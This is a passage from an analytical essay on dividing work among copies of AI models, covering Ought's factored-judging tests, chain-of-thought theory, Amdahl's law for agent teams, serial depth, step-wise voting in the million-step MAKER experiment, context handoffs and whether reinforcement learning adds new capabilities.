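The non-profit research organisation Ought (2020) tested whether people could check an argument when each saw only one step. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was very likely to be either true or false. The expert supported the claim with subclaims and quotations, and a second expert added quotations against it. Judges who had not read the review each estimated how likely one claim or subclaim was to be true, given the evidence for and against it. Ought accepted the main claim only if the judges' estimates supported every step.

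With no evidence, the judges could not tell true claims from false ones. With subclaims and quotations, Ought's best settings accepted 10 of 24 true claims and only one of 25 false claims, so 69% of the verdicts were right. But Ought chose these settings after seeing the results, and with two other settings only 59% and 55% of the verdicts were right. Rejecting every claim would have been right 51% of the time. The judges also disagreed a great deal about the same step.

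Many of the mistakes came from missing context. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists. The quotations supporting it called the characters "kids" and "brats". The review as a whole made clear that the reviewer meant immature adults, but no short quotation showed this. According to Ought, such a claim might seem more than 60% likely from a quotation alone, but less than 10% likely to someone who had read the whole review. Other steps were still too complicated for the judges, who did not notice that the subclaims, even if true, did not establish the main claim.

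Ought hoped that larger arguments with smaller steps would help. But it could not tell from its results whether the extra layer of subclaims made a difference, because the versions with only quotations did almost as well.

A similar loss can happen with AI. *AGISF Week 4* describes an experiment in which an OpenAI model summarised each part of a book, then summarised the summaries until only one was left. Most of the results were good, but the method could miss the overall plot. A detail in the first chapter may become important only because of the ending, and a copy that sees only the first chapter may leave it out. Models can now read an entire book at once, so nobody needs to divide this task, but the same problem affects work too large for one context.

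### When a model knows every part

Even when a model can do each part of a task, it may not be able to combine them. In an early test, EleutherAI, a group that studies language models, had GPT-3, released in 2020, work out expressions such as ((9 × 2 + 7) × 1 − 1), either by answering immediately or by writing out each step.

| Minimum number of operations in sequence | Correct with an immediate answer | Correct with written steps |
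|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.4% | 66.4% |
| 2 | 4.4% | 39.5% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 17.2% |

Extra computation alone did not explain the improvement. When EleutherAI added blank spaces before the answer, to allow as much computation as written steps did, the model did no better than when it answered immediately. But EleutherAI had also given the model ten worked examples that showed how to divide the task. On mathematical word problems with five possible answers, GPT-3 scored 21% to 22% with or without examples of reasoning, barely better than guessing. EleutherAI attributed this partly to the sample solutions, which were unclear and left out some of the ideas needed, such as that distance equals speed times time. Today's models solve such problems easily, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

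Yang, Li and Wipf (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Provably Enables Learning the (Otherwise) Unlearnable*, explain mathematically why the steps in worked examples can matter so much. Chain of thought is the name for the intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. Suppose that the task is to compute a function f that consists of k simpler functions in sequence:

f = fₖ ∘ … ∘ f₂ ∘ f₁.

If each example shows the result of every step, a learner can learn the function for each step separately and then combine them. For a fixed number of steps, the number of examples it needs then depends on the hardest step rather than on the complexity of the whole function.

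One of their cases is sparse parity. The input is a row of zeros and ones, only some of which matter, and the answer depends on whether the number of ones among those is odd or even. If 10 positions out of 100 matter, there are about 17 trillion ways to choose them, and a learner that has found nine still predicts the answer no better than chance, so it cannot tell that it is getting close. But if the examples show whether the count so far is odd or even after each position that matters, the learner can find the positions one at a time, with at most 100 possibilities for each. Yang and colleagues prove that their kind of learner cannot learn sparse parity without intermediate steps, however many examples it sees, though it can with suitable ones. But whoever writes the examples must already know those steps, so the proof does not show that a learner could discover them.

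*Limits of Transformer Language Models on Learning to Compose Algorithms* suggests that training a model on the parts is not enough either. In it, Thomm, Camposampiero and colleagues trained small models from scratch on four tasks and on the component skills of each. The models learned to add and to multiply by a single digit, but they needed more examples to learn long multiplication than to learn both of these skills together.

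In another task, the last two letters of each word matched the first two letters of the next word in a chain. The model had to follow the chain through a jumbled list and write down only the neighbour of each word it visited. Learning this task took a million examples, roughly ten times as many as all the component skills combined. Learning those skills at the same time did not clearly help. GPT-4 and Gemini, which had much broader training, also failed to do the tasks reliably from a description and a few worked examples.

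However, the small model had already mastered an easier version of this task, in which it wrote down both the visited words and their neighbours. Deleting the visited words from that output gives the answer to the harder version. A system could therefore have done the harder task without more training by having the model do the first step and a second copy, or a simple program, do the deletion. Thomm and colleagues also built a small search program with the component skills as ready-made operations, and it learned the harder task from a single example. The failures show that a model may not combine its skills internally, which is a good reason to divide the task explicitly.

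### Dividing a proof

Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about whether thinking divides, but some kinds of work have a division that a computer can produce. Gloeckle, Bakšys and colleagues (2026), in *WybeCoder*, asked AI models to write programs and prove that they were correct. A proof checker called Lean then verified the proofs. When a program repeats a series of instructions in a loop, the model has to find an invariant, which is a condition that remains true after every repetition. One program had to add up the fourth powers of the first n odd numbers. GPT-5 chose the invariant

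15S = i(2i − 1)(2i + 1)(12i² − 7),

where S is the total after i repetitions. After two repetitions, for example, S is 1⁴ + 3⁴ = 82, and both sides equal 1,230.

Software can then divide the proof automatically into three parts. The first shows that the condition is true at the beginning, the second that each repetition keeps it true, and the third that it gives the required answer when the loop ends. If GPT-5 had chosen the condition that S is never negative, the software would have produced three similar parts, but the third would have been impossible to prove. The division is therefore useful only if the model finds the right condition, or invariant. Finding it was fairly easy here because the task's description already included an equivalent formula for the final answer.

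Gloeckle and colleagues compared two ways to do such tasks. In the first, each agent worked on a whole task and revised its attempt after reading Lean's error messages. In the second, separate agents worked on the parts of the proof at the same time, and an agent could ask for a change to the program if its part seemed impossible to prove. On a benchmark called Verina, the divided arrangement was better for only one of four models:

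| Model | Solved by agents working on the whole task | Solved by dividing the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55.6% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5 | 64.6% | 57.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63.3% | 51.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.1% | 66.7% |

The divided system scored lower even though it could use up to 1,024 turns per problem, twice as many as the agents that worked on whole tasks. An agent that handles the whole task can change the program as soon as it sees why a proof fails, while an agent with only one part may not know what the rest requires. Division may help more on longer problems. On sorting programs such as Heapsort, the divided system kept improving over hundreds of model calls, although Gloeckle and colleagues describe this evidence as anecdotal.

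### Learning to find the division

A system may not need to divide a task correctly on the first attempt if it can see the result of each step and adjust. Zenkner, Sesterhenn and Bartelt (2025), in *Shedding Light on Task Decomposition in Program Synthesis*, studied ExeDec, a system that writes short programs from examples of their inputs and outputs. One part of ExeDec predicts the next intermediate result, and another writes a line of code to produce it. In one example, ExeDec had to turn the list [42, −48] into [42, 42], which takes a single operation. It wrongly chose to sort the list first, then corrected the mistake with its next line.

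Zenkner and colleagues removed the part of ExeDec that predicts intermediate results. They ran the other part repeatedly, giving it the current result and the final goal each time. This system was clearly worse at writing programs longer than those in its training, and also worse at combining operations it had only seen separately. On most other kinds of problem it did about as well as ExeDec. Much of the benefit that seemed to come from planning how to divide the task therefore came from trying a step, looking at the result and trying again. These were small models with very limited programming languages, and larger tasks may make it harder to recover from a bad plan.

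Zhang, Li and Khattab (2026), in *The "Mismanaged Geniuses" Hypothesis*, make the much broader claim that current language models already have most of the ability they need for the next big advance, but that people use them badly. They argue that a system could solve unfamiliar problems by giving each instance only familiar kinds of tasks, and that dividing the problem must itself be a familiar kind of task. This last requirement is the third premise, which a model from 1700 could not have met for the fifth-degree equation.

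The main example is the recursive language model, in which a model writes a program that can call the model again on any part of the problem, and those calls can make further calls. A loop of a few lines can divide a text of any length into thousands of pieces. Zhang and colleagues used this arrangement to test a small model, Qwen3-4B, on finding eight target passages in a text of a million tokens, and it failed almost every time. After training on texts of 32,000 tokens with only one target, it found all eight every time. It could probably read the pieces already and only needed to learn how to divide the text. But it learned this through training, and more copies of the untrained model would have had the same difficulty.

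In *A Mini Exercise on the Mismanaged Geniuses Hypothesis (RLMs on LongCoT)*, Zhang and Khattab then tried to improve the division without training. They used 500 problems from LongCoT, a benchmark that links smaller problems which models can solve separately. GPT-5.2 solved 38.7% of them on its own and 50.6% as a recursive language model, but the effect varied widely by subject. The recursive arrangement raised the model's score from 37% to 93% on chess and from 54% to 87% on logic, but lowered it from 26% to 6% on mathematics and from 40% to 11% on computer science. LongCoT's creators had pointed out that running code gives a system an advantage in chess and logic, where ordinary software can find many of the answers.

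Zhang and Khattab read the records of the failed attempts. In many, the model had tried to check every possibility by computer and run out of time. In others, it had divided the problem sensibly and given the parts to other instances, but rarely checked their answers. Overnight, Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code read the records and wrote advice that described how the problems fitted together, worked through an invented example and warned against trying every possibility. With this advice, the recursive system solved 65.6% of the problems. Similar advice generally made GPT-5.2 perform worse without the recursive system, because the model then had to keep track of all the parts in one long chain of reasoning.

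This is good evidence that GPT-5.2 could do more of the parts than its first score suggested, and that another AI model could find a better way to divide the problems. But Claude Code had seen failed attempts at the same problems that Zhang and Khattab then used to measure the improvement. The evidence would be more convincing if the advice came from one half of the benchmark and the system did equally well on the other half. A stricter test would use problems with a different structure and leave the system to work out how to divide them.

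## Tasks whose steps depend on one another

Many copies of a model may not be able to work on a task's steps at the same time, even if the model can do each step. If the second step needs the result of the first, the copy assigned to the second has to wait. A task's serial depth is the length of its longest chain of steps that have to happen one after another. A long chain limits how much time extra copies can save and leaves more places where an error could spoil the result.

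### Amdahl's law

Suppose one copy of a model needs 20 hours to translate a long novel. It spends the first hour deciding how to translate the names and recurring phrases, and the other 19 hours of work can be divided evenly among any number of copies. A hundred copies finish in 1 + 19/100 = 1.19 hours, about 17 times as fast as one copy. A thousand copies take 1.02 hours. No number of copies can finish in less than an hour, so the speed-up can never exceed 20.

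Amdahl's law gives the general rule. If a fraction f of the work divides perfectly among n workers, and one worker has to do the rest alone, the speed-up is

S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/n).

In the example, f is 0.95. If only half of the work divides, even a million copies can't quite double the speed.

Real teams usually do worse than this, because the law assumes that dividing the work takes no time and that the pieces can be as small as necessary. If each chapter of the novel needs a single translator and the longest takes half an hour, the serial depth is an hour and a half, and the speed-up cannot exceed about 13.

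Making each copy faster avoids this limit. Doubling the number of copies from 100 to 200 cuts the time only from 1.19 to 1.10 hours, while doubling the speed of each copy cuts it to 0.6 hours. The limit applies only to a single job of fixed size, so an operator with a hundred novels could give one to each copy, and no copy would have to wait for another.

### Testing the law on teams of agents

In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) tested the law on teams of one to five agents. The agents wrote a library of mathematical functions, analysed data or drew a picture in code, and each job had 20 subtasks. In the most parallel version of each job, 18 of the subtasks were independent. In a mixed version, ten formed a chain, and in the most serial version, 16 depended on one another. The researchers set f at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 for the three versions,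 so under the law five agents could work at most 3.6, 1.7 and 1.2 times as fast as one.

When the researchers assigned the subtasks in advance, the teams gained most on the parallel jobs and least on the serial ones, as the law predicts. On the parallel jobs, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash fell short of the limit, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not fall measurably short. On the serial jobs, teams used 5.8 times as many tokens as a single agent on average and finished only 1.13 times as fast.

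Teams that had to divide the work themselves had a median speed-up of 0.88, compared with 1.36 for teams with assigned subtasks, so the typical team that divided its own work was slower than one agent. Agents in these teams edited the same file at the same time, overwrote each other's code and started subtasks before the ones they depended on were ready. However, these teams spent less time waiting for slow teammates, because a faster agent could take over unfinished work.

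The researchers had fixed the dependencies in advance, so the comparison with Amdahl's law was straightforward. In most real projects, the agents would also have to work out which parts depend on which.

Some parts of a job can proceed at the same time but still affect one another. Ilin and Richtárik (2026), in *Local Work, Global Progress*, studied robots that share a floor. Three agents each planned routes for three robots, which could collide with the other agents' robots. After each round of planning, a program checked the routes and accepted only changes that improved the plan as a whole. It also reported the collisions it found to each agent. With these reports, the agents found a collision-free plan in every run, and their plans were better than those of a single agent controlling all the robots. Without the reports, they rarely avoided collisions. On a larger version of the problem,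 six agents searched about twice as fast as one in the median case.

Ilin and Richtárik also prove that such a team keeps making progress under certain conditions. One condition is that whenever the plan can still improve, some agent can improve it by changing only its own part. Software often violates this condition. If two parts of a program exchange data in a certain format, changing the format in only one breaks the program, so the team would reject either change on its own. A single agent in charge of both parts could change them together.

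### Problems without a parallel shortcut

Some tasks seem to require a long chain of steps but have a much faster parallel method. One worker adding a million numbers needs 999,999 additions, one after another. Half a million workers can add the numbers in pairs, then keep adding the results in pairs until one total remains. This takes 20 rounds, so the task has a serial depth of 20.

*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) argues that many important problems can't be efficiently split into parts that are solved in parallel. It gives the example of Sudoku. In an easy puzzle, many squares can be filled in independently, so several players would finish sooner than one. In a hard puzzle, each square depends on others, so extra players would help little.

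They make this precise with circuits, networks of simple logical units arranged in layers. A circuit's depth, or number of layers, corresponds to the time it takes, and its width, or number of units in a layer, corresponds to the number of workers. A problem counts as parallel if some family of circuits solves it with width that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size N, and depth that grows no faster than a fixed power of log N. Adding numbers meets this standard. Problems that don't meet it are inherently serial.

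One example from Liu and colleagues is a row of cells, each containing 0 or 1. A rule called Rule 110 produces the next row by looking at each cell and its two neighbours. The rule is easy to apply because there are only eight possible cases. A thousand copies could share the work of computing each row, but they would have to finish one row before starting the next. Nobody knows a general way to jump straight to the millionth row. Rule 110 can carry out any computation, so a fast parallel method for predicting it would also give one for every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in a reasonable time. Most computer scientists think this is impossible. The claim of Liu and colleagues depends on that assumption, which nobody has proved.

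Extra copies can sometimes replace sequential steps, but the number required may grow exponentially with the length of the input. If the input has 100 binary digits, the operator could in theory assign one copy to each possible input and have it remember the answer, but that would take about 10³⁰ copies.

Earlier researchers had proved a related limit for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer produces each token by passing its input through a fixed number of layers, so, on the same unproved assumption, it cannot solve inherently serial problems of arbitrary size in a single pass. This limit no longer applies when the model writes out intermediate steps, because each token can depend on the previous ones. A single instance that writes a million tokens can carry out a far longer chain of dependent steps than a million instances that each write one token.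 Liu and colleagues also prove a limit for diffusion models, which produce an answer by refining random noise over many steps. If each step uses a network with a fixed number of layers, these models cannot solve inherently serial problems, however many steps they take.

*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* also claims that answering mathematical questions, predicting how objects move and making sequences of decisions are, in general, inherently serial. *Recurrence-Complete Frame-based Action Models* (2025) extends the idea to AI design. It suggests that a category of abilities may be available only to models that compute serially, and gives repeated debugging of code as a likely example.

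These results concern the hardest cases. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a parallel method may solve most cases in practice, or find an answer that is close enough. A weather forecaster, for example, does not need the exact position of every molecule.

If a problem is inherently serial, a more intelligent system faces the same limit as the copies. It would have to run faster, accept an approximate answer or notice a shortcut in the particular case. Only noticing a shortcut depends on insight, and copies with enough insight could notice it too.

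### How errors accumulate

A long chain can also fail because one step goes wrong. If each step succeeds with probability p, and any error ruins the result, the chance of completing s steps is p^s. At 99% per step, a model completes 100 steps 37% of the time and 1,000 steps about 0.004% of the time. To complete a million steps half the time, it would need an error rate below one in a million.

Many real tasks allow people to correct mistakes along the way. A programmer who makes a mistake on one line can run the program, see that it fails and correct the line. The formula p^s applies when nobody catches the mistake before later steps build on it. Copies can help by checking each step before the next one begins.

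### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested this with the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, leading models that wrote out the whole solution usually succeeded with up to five or six disks and almost always failed with more.

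In the MAKER system, each call to the model produces a single move. Each instance receives a description of the strategy, the current positions of the disks and the previous move. It returns the next move and the resulting positions, which go to the next instance.

At each step, several instances answer the same question, and the system keeps asking until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. With k = 3, three matching answers settle the step. If the first three split two to one, the leading answer needs the next two votes, or more if the other answer gets another vote first.

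To see why this works, suppose that each vote is right with probability p and that all wrong votes agree, which is the worst case. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead. Swapping right and wrong in that sequence gives one that ends with the wrong answer k ahead, and the original is always (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as the swapped one. So those are the odds that the right answer wins. With p = 0.99 and k = 3, they are 99³ to 1, or 970,299 to 1. The chance of getting all s steps right is

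P = (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)^(−s).

For a model that is right 99% of the time, the formula gives:

| Steps | No voting | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 90% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000,000 | almost 0% | almost 0% | 36% | 99% |

Voting is also fairly cheap. Each vote moves the right answer ahead by 2p − 1 on average, so a step takes about k/(2p − 1) votes, or just over four when p is 0.99 and k is 4. If c is the price of one answer, the total cost is about

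csk / (2p − 1).

The necessary k grows only with the logarithm of s, so the total cost grows as s ln s. In the table, going from a thousand steps to a million while keeping at least a 90% chance of success raises k from 2 to 4, so the cost rises about two thousandfold for a thousandfold increase in steps.

This low cost depends on voting after every step. If each instance instead wrote 1,000 moves before a vote, two instances would rarely produce the same correct sequence. With 99% accuracy on each move, the operator would need over 20,000 attempts, on average, to get one fully correct sequence.

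Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without extended reasoning, which got roughly one move in a thousand wrong. They estimated that k = 3 would give at least a 95% chance of success, and the system completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error. The reasoning model o3-mini made fewer errors per move but would have cost more overall, so extra copies of a weak model were the cheaper way to get reliability on this task.

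As with a majority vote, the method works only if the right answer is the most likely one at every step. Some moves had unusually high error rates, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. Meyerson and colleagues reduced such shared errors by discarding answers that were longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because both were signs that the model had become confused.

*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) gives a more general mathematical account of why checking helps, and presents MAKER as an example. Under its assumptions, checks along the way keep the final error rate near zero even in very deep tasks. But its theory covers agents that fail by giving no answer, while MAKER's instances sometimes gave wrong answers with no sign of doubt.

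### What the million steps required

Meyerson and colleagues divided the task into single moves in advance and specified the strategy in every instance's prompt. Models often suggest the same strategy when nobody gives them one, so they could probably have found it themselves. But the researchers distinguish insight, which includes finding a plan, from execution, and they deliberately tested only execution.

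MAKER therefore greatly extended what the system could do without giving any instance a new capability. GPT-4.1-mini could already make each move correctly almost every time. The system reduced the error rate and gave each instance only what it needed, which let it complete a task that the model could not complete in one attempt.

Meyerson and colleagues say that a single-agent system could not achieve this result. That is true of an agent that writes all the moves in one context, but one instance at a time could have cast every vote if the operator had cleared its context between votes. Running the voters in parallel only saved time. The moves still happened one after another, so adding more copies would not have reduced the million steps that had to run in sequence.

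The puzzle also requires less serial work than the method suggests. A short, known formula gives any move directly from its place in the sequence, so a thousand copies could each have written a thousand or so moves at the same time. A new idea could shorten the chain of dependent steps, which adding more votes could not do.

In a preliminary experiment, Meyerson and colleagues had the system work out for itself how to divide a problem. Some agents proposed ways to split the problem into two simpler ones, others voted on the proposals, and the process repeated until the pieces were small enough to solve. The researchers report promising results on multiplying large numbers. This is a useful start, but textbooks already explain how to break multiplication into smaller steps, so it remains open whether the system could divide a problem that nobody has divided before.

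### Full contexts and incomplete notes

The formula p^s assumes that every step is equally reliable. In practice, an agent that works for a long time fills its context with old material and often becomes less accurate. A fresh instance avoids this, but it has only the information its predecessor passes on. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) works out when a fresh start is worth the lost information.

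In their simplest model, the chance of failing at a step rises by λ for every token of context. (They use the negative logarithm of the success rate, which is nearly the same when failures are rare.) Each step adds t tokens. A new agent can take over after every step, starting with a note of u tokens, and whatever the note leaves out adds h to the chance of failure. Over L steps, a single agent pays an average of about λtL/2 per step for its growing context. Each new agent pays h for the missing information and λu for reading the note. Handing over is therefore better when

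L > 2(h + λu) / (λt).

Anchan and Sen give an example with λ = 0.000005, t = 400, u = 300 and h = 0.02. The right-hand side is 21.5, so a chain of agents does better from 22 steps on. Handing over less often can be better still, because each note loses something. In the example, the best length of service is between four and five steps.

If accuracy doesn't fall as the context grows, λ is zero and a single agent is always at least as good as several. Other theorists had reached the same conclusion by assuming that an agent makes perfect use of its context. A model that handles long contexts better needs fewer handoffs, so improving the model can remove the reason for dividing the work.

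Anchan and Sen tested the idea with gpt-oss-20b, an openly available model, which had to track an account balance through a series of transactions. Some transactions referred to earlier ones. For example, a bank might set aside an amount and release it up to twelve steps later, giving only a reference number. A single agent got 2.7% of transactions wrong when its context held fewer than 2,000 tokens, and 71% when it held more than 36,000. A small part of the rise came from percentage fees, because a wrong balance made the fee wrong too.

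In the alternative arrangement, a new agent took over every five transactions. Its predecessor left a note with the balance, the amounts still set aside and the last twelve transactions. The researchers compared how often each arrangement ended with exactly the right balance:

| Number of transactions | One agent | A new agent every five transactions |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49% | 64% |
| 50 | 4% | 18% |
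| 100 | 0% | 10% |

Anchan and Sen measured the single agent and the handoffs separately, and estimated from those measurements that decomposition starts to outperform the single agent at 10 transactions, with a plausible range of 6 to 27. They tested no series shorter than 20, so nobody has observed this crossover. They also settled some details of the analysis after finishing all the runs, which makes the agreement with their predictions less impressive. The size of the handoff loss is also uncertain, since their range for it includes zero.

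The loss of accuracy in long contexts also depends on the task. In an earlier experiment, Anchan and Sen gave the same model arithmetic problems after up to 63,000 tokens of irrelevant text. It solved them about as well as it did without the text, but it left out the required answer line in 25.5% of cases, up from none. The number was still right in most of these cases, but an automatic system that reads only the answer line would count them all as failures.

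Simple handoffs also explain much of MAKER's success. For a million steps to succeed, each handoff can add only about one chance in a million of failure. MAKER could achieve this because the next instance needs only the previous move and a short list of the positions of 20 disks. The state of an account is harder to summarise, since any recent transaction might matter later. In a long investigation, it may not be clear in advance which abandoned idea or odd result will be important.

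Longer chains of specialists can do worse than shorter ones. *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (Sander, Pan and colleagues, 2026) compared one, three, five and seven agents on command-line tasks. The agents worked in turn and left each other summaries. Results were best with five agents and worse with seven, partly because runs exceeded the time limit. Adding agents helped only when the underlying model was capable enough.

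### Which kinds of task benefit from division

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams on six benchmarks, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. It tested four kinds of team: independent agents, agents under a coordinator, agents that discussed the work, and agents that had both a coordinator and discussion. A team had about the same total number of working rounds as a single agent, so each team member had fewer. The table gives the average change in success for the worst and best kind of team, relative to a single agent.

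| Type of task | Worst team | Best team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis (Finance-Agent) | +57% | +81% |
| Web research (BrowseComp-Plus) | −35% | +9% |
| Office work (Workbench) | −11% | +6% |
| Typed computer commands (Terminal-Bench) | −19% | +2% |
| Repairing software (SWE-bench Verified) | −15% | −2% |
| Making items in the game Minecraft (PlanCraft) | −70% | −39% |

In financial analysis, agents could examine regulatory filings, news and other sources at the same time. A coordinator then combined their findings, and the average score rose from 34.9% to 63.1%. On PlanCraft, adding a coordinator lowered the score from 56.8% to 28.2%.

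Kim and colleagues attribute the failure on PlanCraft to the sequential nature of the tasks, but their own example suggests a simpler cause, which is that the team divided a task that needed no division. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, put the stone in place and made the wall in three turns. The team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to make the wall, although a single agent could look up the recipe instantly and every agent could already see the inventory. The team used much of its budget on messages. A coordinator that gave the whole task to one agent would have avoided most of the loss.

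Independent agents had the worst score on PlanCraft, but the system joined their answers together without voting on them or checking them. Best-of-N with a good verifier might have done much better.

Kim and colleagues built a statistical model to predict how well each arrangement would do. It explained only about 37% of the variation in scores on tasks held out from the analysis, but it correctly predicted the best arrangement in 87% of held-out cases. The small differences on Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench are less certain than the others, because each arrangement attempted only 20 tasks from each.

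Teams also tended to stop helping once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks. The strongest models in the experiment, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are now well behind the best. If the pattern holds for newer models, teams with the same total budget will add less, because single agents will pass that level on more kinds of work.

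## How training adds an ability that copies lack

Dividing a task, voting on each step and sharing notes all improve a model's results without changing its weights. Training changes the weights, so in principle it can give a single instance an ability that no number of copies of the earlier model had. Researchers disagree about how often this happens in reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts and has driven much of models' recent progress in mathematics and programming.

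### How to tell whether a capability is new

If training raises a model's success rate on a problem from one attempt in 200 to one in two, about 140 copies of the earlier model could match one copy of the trained model. Training adds a new capability only if one copy of the trained model can do something the earlier model fails to do no matter how many attempts it gets.

Researchers cannot make unlimited attempts, so they plot pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, for the model before training (the base model) and after. If the trained model does better at k = 1 but the base model catches up as k grows, training has mainly made existing successes more frequent. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) sets a stricter condition for a new capability: given the same large number of attempts, the trained model must solve problems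 that the base model did not.

The comparison can mislead, partly because some answers are easy to guess. On AIME, an American mathematics competition, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right one. A base model might therefore catch up at large k without any valid reasoning.

Too few attempts can cause the opposite mistake. Suppose a base model and a trained model each solve a certain problem 10% of the time, and each gets eight attempts. There is about a 25% chance that only the trained model will solve it, which would look like a new capability. It is equally likely that only the base model will solve it, so researchers need to count apparent losses as well as gains.

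If the verifier rejects correct answers because their format is unfamiliar, training that teaches only the expected format will also look like an improvement in mathematics.

### Why base models catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual problems. In each case, the trained model did better with one attempt, but the base model overtook it when both had tens or hundreds of attempts.

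In one experiment, they trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | Solved with one attempt | Solved at least once in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training nearly tripled the success rate of a single attempt, but it slightly reduced the share of problems the model could solve within 256 attempts. With a perfect verifier, 256 copies of the untrained model would solve more than twice as many problems as one copy of the trained model.

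The base and trained models also solved mostly the same problems. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, the base model solved 23 and a trained version solved 19, all of them among those 23. In a sample of programming problems, the base model solved 19 of the 20 that the trained model solved.

To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the hardest AIME problems that it had solved. They left out one ambiguous problem and found at least one valid solution to five of the other six. But validity can be hard to judge. In one solution that they print as correct, the model had to find how many of a town's 900 residents own all four of certain items. It used the right formula but put one total at 1,924 instead of 2,024 and another at 805 instead of 905. The mistakes cancelled out, so the answer was right. The programming results are stronger evidence, because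 a program is unlikely to pass a whole set of tests by luck.

The way reinforcement learning works helps to explain the pattern. The model attempts each problem several times, and a verifier gives each attempt a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A common method then gives attempt i the score

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r),

where r is the list of rewards for all the attempts at that problem. Training makes the tokens in attempts with positive scores more likely and those in attempts with negative scores less likely. If one attempt in eight succeeds, it scores about 2.6 and each failure scores about −0.4. If all eight fail, they all score zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. At a success rate of one in 1,000, all eight attempts fail 99.2% of the time. The problems that most need a new idea are therefore the ones that teach the model least.

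Other kinds of training do not have this limit. In distillation, a model learns from solutions written by a stronger model, so it can learn from steps it would almost never have produced itself. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 outperformed its base model by a wide margin at every number of attempts they tested. Distillation can clearly add a capability, but some system or person must have had it first.

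### What twenty trained models gained

Yue and colleagues mostly studied base models that had not yet learned to reason at length. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) examined 20 released models, with 1.5 billion to 32 billion weights, whose base models had already learned to do so. Each model made eight attempts at each physics and mathematics problem, under a token limit.

A token limit makes success rates harder to interpret, because an attempt that runs out of tokens counts as a failure. For a limit B,

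pass@1(B) = (share of attempts that finish) × (share of finished attempts that are right).

If a base model finishes 60% of its attempts and gets 80% of those right, it scores 48%. A trained model that finishes 90% with the same accuracy scores 72%, although it has only learned to finish sooner. Yang therefore divided each trained model's gain into three parts. Finishing measures how often the model answers in time, and reliability measures how often its finished answers are right. Reach is the gain from problems that the trained model solves but its base model gets wrong in all eight finished attempts, minus the base model's gain from problems where the reverse is true.

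With limits of about 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, finishing within the limit accounted for 82% of the change. When the base model had enough tokens to finish, the gain came mainly from reliability. Reach added an average of 0.3 percentage points on the main physics set, and at most 2.1 points for any model on any of the four problem sets.

Yang also checked 144 cases in which the trained model had solved a physics problem and the base model had not, and found only five real differences in physics. In most of the other cases, the base model solved the problem when it got more attempts, the trained model's advantage disappeared in new samples, or the two answers differed only in form.

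In a further check, language models compared right and wrong solutions to 40 problems that the trained models solved more often than the base model. In 12 cases, the only difference was in the form of the answer or the grading. In the remaining cases, they identified 26 decisive steps, all of which also appeared in the base model's attempts. For 17 of these steps, the base model's wrong attempts included the step but did not carry it through.

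These results support Yue and colleagues, but they depend partly on Yang's definition of reach. If the base model never solves a problem but runs out of tokens on even one attempt, any gain on that problem counts as finishing or reliability rather than reach. Such problems accounted for between a tenth and a third of the gain. With a much larger limit of 64,000 tokens, the base models still solved fewer than half of the ones the trained models had solved, so some of this gain may have been a new ability. The models were also much smaller than the leading ones, and a language model made nearly all the judgements about individual steps.

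### When reliability is enough

Reinforcement learning can matter as much as a new ability even if it only makes existing successes more frequent. Errors accumulate over a long task, so if training raises a model's success rate per step from 95% to 99.9%, its chance of completing 1,000 steps without a mistake rises from about 5 × 10⁻²³ to 37%. No feasible number of independent copies of the earlier model could match that. By the usual test, the trained model has gained a capability for the whole task but not for any single step. Copies of the earlier model could still match the trained model by checking each other after every step, as they did in the million-move puzzle, but only if someone can divide the task that way.

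Training also changes when a verifier is needed. If a developer trains a model on 100,000 problems with known answers, the model may then answer similar questions more reliably, even when nobody knows the answers. Someone using many copies of the untrained model would still need a verifier to pick out the right answer.

### New skills from old ones

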